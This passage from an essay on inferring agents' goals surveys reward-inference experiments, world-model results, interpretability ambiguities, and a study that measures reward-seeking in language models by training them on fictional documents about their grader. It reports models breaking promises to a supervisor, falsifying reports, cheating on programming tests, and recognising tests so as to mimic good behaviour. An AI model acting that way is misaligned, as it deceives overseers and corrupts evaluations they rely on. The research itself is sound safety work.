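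With eight rooms, her experiments could go as follows:

1. She pairs up the rooms. In each room, one action keeps the agent there and the other takes it to the paired room, so its choice reveals which room it likes at least as much. One experiment tests four pairs and halves the number of candidates for the best room. Three experiments find the best room, and the same method finds the worst.
2. In each of the other six rooms, she lets the agent choose between staying forever and a gamble that sends it to the best or the worst room forever. She adjusts the odds after each experiment, which halves the range of possible values for every room at once. On a scale where the worst room is 0 and the best is 1, seven experiments determine every room's value to within one hundredth.

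The second step uses the same kind of gamble that determined the kitchen's utility in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of rooms and the precision she wants.

Amin and Singh distinguish "experimental" ambiguity, which further experiments can remove, from "representational" ambiguity, which no experiment can remove. In their setting, the only representational ambiguity is in the unit and zero of the reward scale, except that experiments also can't rule out equal rewards everywhere, because these fit any behaviour. They therefore require a method to give the right answer only for agents whose true rewards are not equal everywhere.

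Potential shaping is missing from this list because Amin and Singh give each state a single reward, whereas shaping with unequal potentials produces rewards that depend on both the state an agent leaves and the state it enters. Without that restriction, an experimenter could not detect the potentials by rearranging the rooms, because shaping leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor. Changing the lift's probabilities, however, does separate a robot with rewards of 2 and 0 from one with rewards of 1 and 1.

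The assumption that the agent acts optimally matters just as much. Without it, the experimenter could try any number of environments and still face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling goals from mistakes.

Few experimenters can control where every action leads, so Amin and Singh also study an experimenter who can only add walls to a maze. Suppose an agent always takes a shortest route to square x, and goes through square y whenever that makes the route no longer. It may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward at y. Adding walls can distinguish these explanations. If the agent then settles at y when y is four steps away and x is eleven, it must value y. With a discount factor of 0.8 and no rewards elsewhere, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent, of the reward at x.

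The simulations used mazes with 100 squares and a largest reward of 10. Even the best method that used a single maze misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5. An effective way to identify the rewards was to choose each new maze so that it ruled out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

### Setting an agent many tasks

An experimenter can also keep the environment fixed and give the agent different goals. If the agent pursues whatever goal it is given, its choices show how well its behaviour is adapted to the way the environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains an approximately correct model of its environment.

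Suppose a lift reaches the library 70 percent of the time. A robot can succeed by pressing a red button and then reaching the library on at most k of its next 50 rides, or by pressing a blue button and then reaching it on more than k. Blue is the better bet when k is 10, and red is better when k is 45. A competent robot switches from blue to red when k is about 35, which is 70 percent of 50. Anyone who sees where the robot switches can therefore estimate the lift's probability without riding it.

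For the general result, let P be the true probability of an outcome, and let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a task. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The error in the estimate is then at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.7 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and at most 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often as the best possible. Long tasks therefore reveal a lot even about an agent that often fails. If an agent is good only at goals it must reach on the next step, its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it is optimal.

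The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it sees the whole state, and that it never randomizes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions and requires competence at a narrower range of goals. For agents that randomize, δ has to be below one half, and the estimates are less accurate. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of their method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

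These results recover the environment's real probabilities, but they don't show that the agent uses a model of them to plan. They also assume we already know what the agent is pursuing, which is what we wanted to find out. If the robot switched when k is 25 because it likes pressing red buttons, the method would estimate the lift's probability at 50 percent. Like Savage's assumption that utilities don't depend on the state, the assumption that the robot wants only the assigned goal holds desires fixed so that bets can reveal probabilities. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent is competent by the standards of its own world model, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

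Success at many tasks in one environment also requires less knowledge than success in many environments. An agent can plan perfectly in one environment without knowing which of two correlated variables influences the other. The medical AI could need that knowledge when the hospital starts to control blood pressure.

### Changing what a language model believes

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, with an automated grader that scores each answer. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. The two goals lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what the model believes about the grader:

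1. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and transcripts about a fictional world. In this world, for example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The documents describe these preferences but not how any AI responds to them.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model they are testing on these documents. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
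3. Both copies do the same programming tasks. If the model follows the grader, the first copy will use more double quotation marks than the second.

The second authority is necessary because models draw conclusions about one authority from what they learn about another. In an early experiment, a model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Likewise, a model that changes its behavior after learning only what the grader wants could be trying to please users, having concluded that they want the same thing.

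Højmark and colleagues compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European laws, which served as a control. They tested three matters of coding style that have no correct answer. To check the method, they trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right authority each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training, and point out that it still leaned towards users more than the original model did. This is plausible, but someone testing an unfamiliar model won't know the right answer in advance, so they can't tell a surprising result from a faulty measurement.

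They then tested four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to follow the grader over each of the other authorities grew from the earliest stage to the latest. Its preferences among the other authorities changed little. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

In a further experiment, the documents set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing its work.

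| Stage of training | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The same pattern appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports. The method also detected a difference between ordinary models and models that had learned to cheat on programming tests. For one style feature, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

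Comparing two copies helps with some errors. If the documents make honesty more prominent in general, both copies become more honest, which doesn't by itself create a gap between them. A gap could arise if the documents about graders were more convincing than those about the leadership. But Højmark and colleagues used the same documents at every stage of training, so this difference can't easily explain why the gap grew. They also considered whether later versions absorb the documents better, and found that this didn't account for the result. However, their evidence that the gap grew comes from a single training run.

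The test doesn't determine why a model follows the grader. Approval might be its final goal, or a way to avoid modification and protect some other goal. In both cases, the model responds to what it thinks the grader rewards. The two kinds of model could behave differently once the grader has no power over them, but the test doesn't cover that situation.

### When a model recognizes the test

Højmark and colleagues train beliefs into a model partly because stating them in a prompt can reveal the purpose of the test. In one example, a model reasons that it should follow the users because graders will reward that choice. In another, GPT-5.5 treats the conflict between grader and user as a test and writes the code that the user would want. The researchers selected these examples, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

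Good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of good goals when a model can recognize the tests. Suppose a model that wants to serve users sides with the user over the grader in 95 percent of tests, while a reward-seeker that doesn't suspect a test does so in 10 percent. Siding with the user is then 9.5 times as likely from the first model as from the second. If the reward-seeker recognizes 80 percent of tests and imitates the first model in those, it sides with the user in 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 10 = 78 percent of tests, and siding with the user is only about 1.2 times as likely from the first model. Siding with the grader remains fairly informative, since the reward-seeker still does it in 22 percent of tests and the first model in 5 percent.

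Training on documents makes the test harder to recognize, but the model may not have acquired the belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers have to check for such a belief in the same ways as any other, and that the technique is less reliable for implausible claims. Højmark and colleagues found that their models often recalled the new information when asked directly but not while doing a task. Unchanged behaviour could therefore mean that the model doesn't care about the grader, or that it didn't think of what the documents said. They also worry that more capable models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide their response.

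### Symmetries inside a network

Researchers can also examine the network itself. A neural network consists of units that pass numbers to each other, and the weights are the factors that multiply these numbers. Reordering the units in a layer changes the weights without changing what the network computes, and at least two other kinds of change do the same.

- Scale: suppose a unit multiplies its input by 3 and passes the result on if it is positive, and the next layer multiplies it by 2. Replacing 3 with 6 and 2 with 1 gives the same output for every input.
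- Coordinates: suppose one part of a network passes on two numbers, a and b, and the next part computes 3a + b. The first part could instead pass on their sum and their difference. The next part would get the same answer by doubling the sum and adding the difference.

The change of coordinates works only if nothing between the two parts acts on each number separately. For example, a unit that removed negative values would treat a and b differently from their sum and difference.

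These symmetries are another reason not to read an agent's goals directly from stored numbers. A weight of 6 in one robot's network can have the same effect on the next layer as a weight of 3 in another's, if the first weight multiplies an input of 1 and the second an input of 2.

### Several explanations of one network

Even effects on the output may not determine a unique explanation. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find understandable algorithms in trained networks. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces its behavior on some task, and then try to explain what the circuit computes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests whether these methods give unique answers, and reports four ways in which they don't:

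- Several circuits can reproduce one network's behavior perfectly.
- One circuit can have several valid interpretations.
- Several algorithms can match the network's internal causes and effects perfectly.
- One algorithm can match several different parts of the network's internal activity equally well.

To test for a causal match, a researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies part of its internal activity from one run into the other. If the network carries out the proposed algorithm, its output should change as the algorithm's output would under the corresponding swap. A change of this kind is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researcher has intervened on the network. But the researcher has to specify how the network's activity corresponds to the steps of the algorithm.

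In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm perfectly if there is no limit on how complicated that correspondence can be. They also found perfect matches in language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The usual remedy is to allow only simple correspondences, such as linear ones, but this assumes that networks store information in a simple form. Richens and colleagues raise a related concern about probes, which are classifiers that researchers train to read information from a network's activity. When a probe succeeds, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, in the probe, or in both together.

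Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for dividing a network's activity into understandable features, have a similar problem. In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues found that larger autoencoders contain features that smaller ones lack, and that many features divide further. A feature for Einstein, for example, divided into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. They concluded that the tool doesn't produce a unique set of basic units, and suggested that researchers choose a size to suit their purpose.

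The choice of scale for an explanation is often harmless, as a map of countries and a map of cities can both be accurate. Having several explanations is a problem when they disagree about the effect of something a developer wants to do. If two circuits both reproduce a network's behavior, but deleting only one of them removes a dangerous ability, the developer has a good way to choose between them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also refers to an existing framework that requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests, which could exclude explanations that pass only one.

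### From internal activity to beliefs and goals

Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's intentional stance. We can usually work out one of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions if we know the other two. For instance, if a hungry dog runs to a cupboard, it probably believes there is food inside. Smith and colleagues argue that this is harder for language models because nobody knows what drives to attribute to the models, the models' beliefs change easily with the prompt, and in an ordinary conversation there is no clear difference between what a model does and what it says.

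Smith and colleagues illustrate the second problem with Google's Gemini. When its instructions said it was Qwen, a model from another company, the researchers had great difficulty getting Gemini to say otherwise. When its instructions cast it as a character such as a secret agent, asking it to stop roleplaying almost always brought back its usual identity. They suggest that the first prompt changed what Gemini believed, while the second led it to play a role. If so, Gemini's false statement that it is Qwen is not a lie, and a lie detector that does not flag it is working correctly.

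Some questions about beliefs may have no answer. A person who says he left his keycard at home may have no exact belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Smith and colleagues think several descriptions of a system's beliefs may predict its behavior equally well, with no further fact about which is right. Differences between those descriptions would then be surplus structure.

A goal may also lack an obvious location inside a system. A chess program can regularly attack by moving one piece out of the way of another even if no component represents this tactic, because the moves come from a general search. Smith and colleagues use this example to explain why deception might have no consistent internal sign for a detector to find. So failing to find a representation of a goal is weak evidence that the system doesn't pursue it.

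More recent evidence shows that some relevant representations exist. Højmark and colleagues summarize 2026 reports by Anthropic on its own models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish environments where cheating was easier from those where it was harder. Changing the model's activity to counteract its representation of the grader altered its behavior and lowered its training reward.

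The last result is the strongest, because it shows that the representation affects what the model does, not only that a probe can read it. But it doesn't show that the grader's approval is one of the model's goals. A model whose goal was to help its users might also use information about the grader, for example to work out what a vague task requires. Changing the representation might also disturb other activity in the network.

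### Using the methods together

Each way of enlarging the evidence removes some ambiguities and introduces new assumptions.

| Evidence | What it can settle | What a researcher must assume or check |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior in new environments | How an action's reward depends on its outcome; preferences between options that never occurred together | The agent noticed the change and is still choosing well |
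| Behavior on many assigned tasks | What model of the environment the agent's policy contains | The agent pursues the goals it receives |
| Behavior after a change of belief | Which of several named authorities the agent follows in those tasks | The new belief took hold, nothing else relevant changed, and the agent didn't see through the test |
| Internal activity | Whether two systems with the same behavior work differently; whether a representation affects behavior | The researcher has a suitable way to divide up the activity and match it to an algorithm |

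These methods are most useful when one can check what another assumes. After training a model on documents about its grader, a researcher could use a probe to see whether the new information is active during a task. If it is active and the behavior stays the same, a lack of reward-seeking becomes a more likely explanation than a failure of memory. Behavior can also test an interpretation of a network. If an engineer concludes from a robot's network that it seeks books and not warmth, she can predict that it will still go to the library after the radiator is moved to the kitchen. If it does, that rules out any explanation that fit the network equally well but implied a trip to the kitchen.
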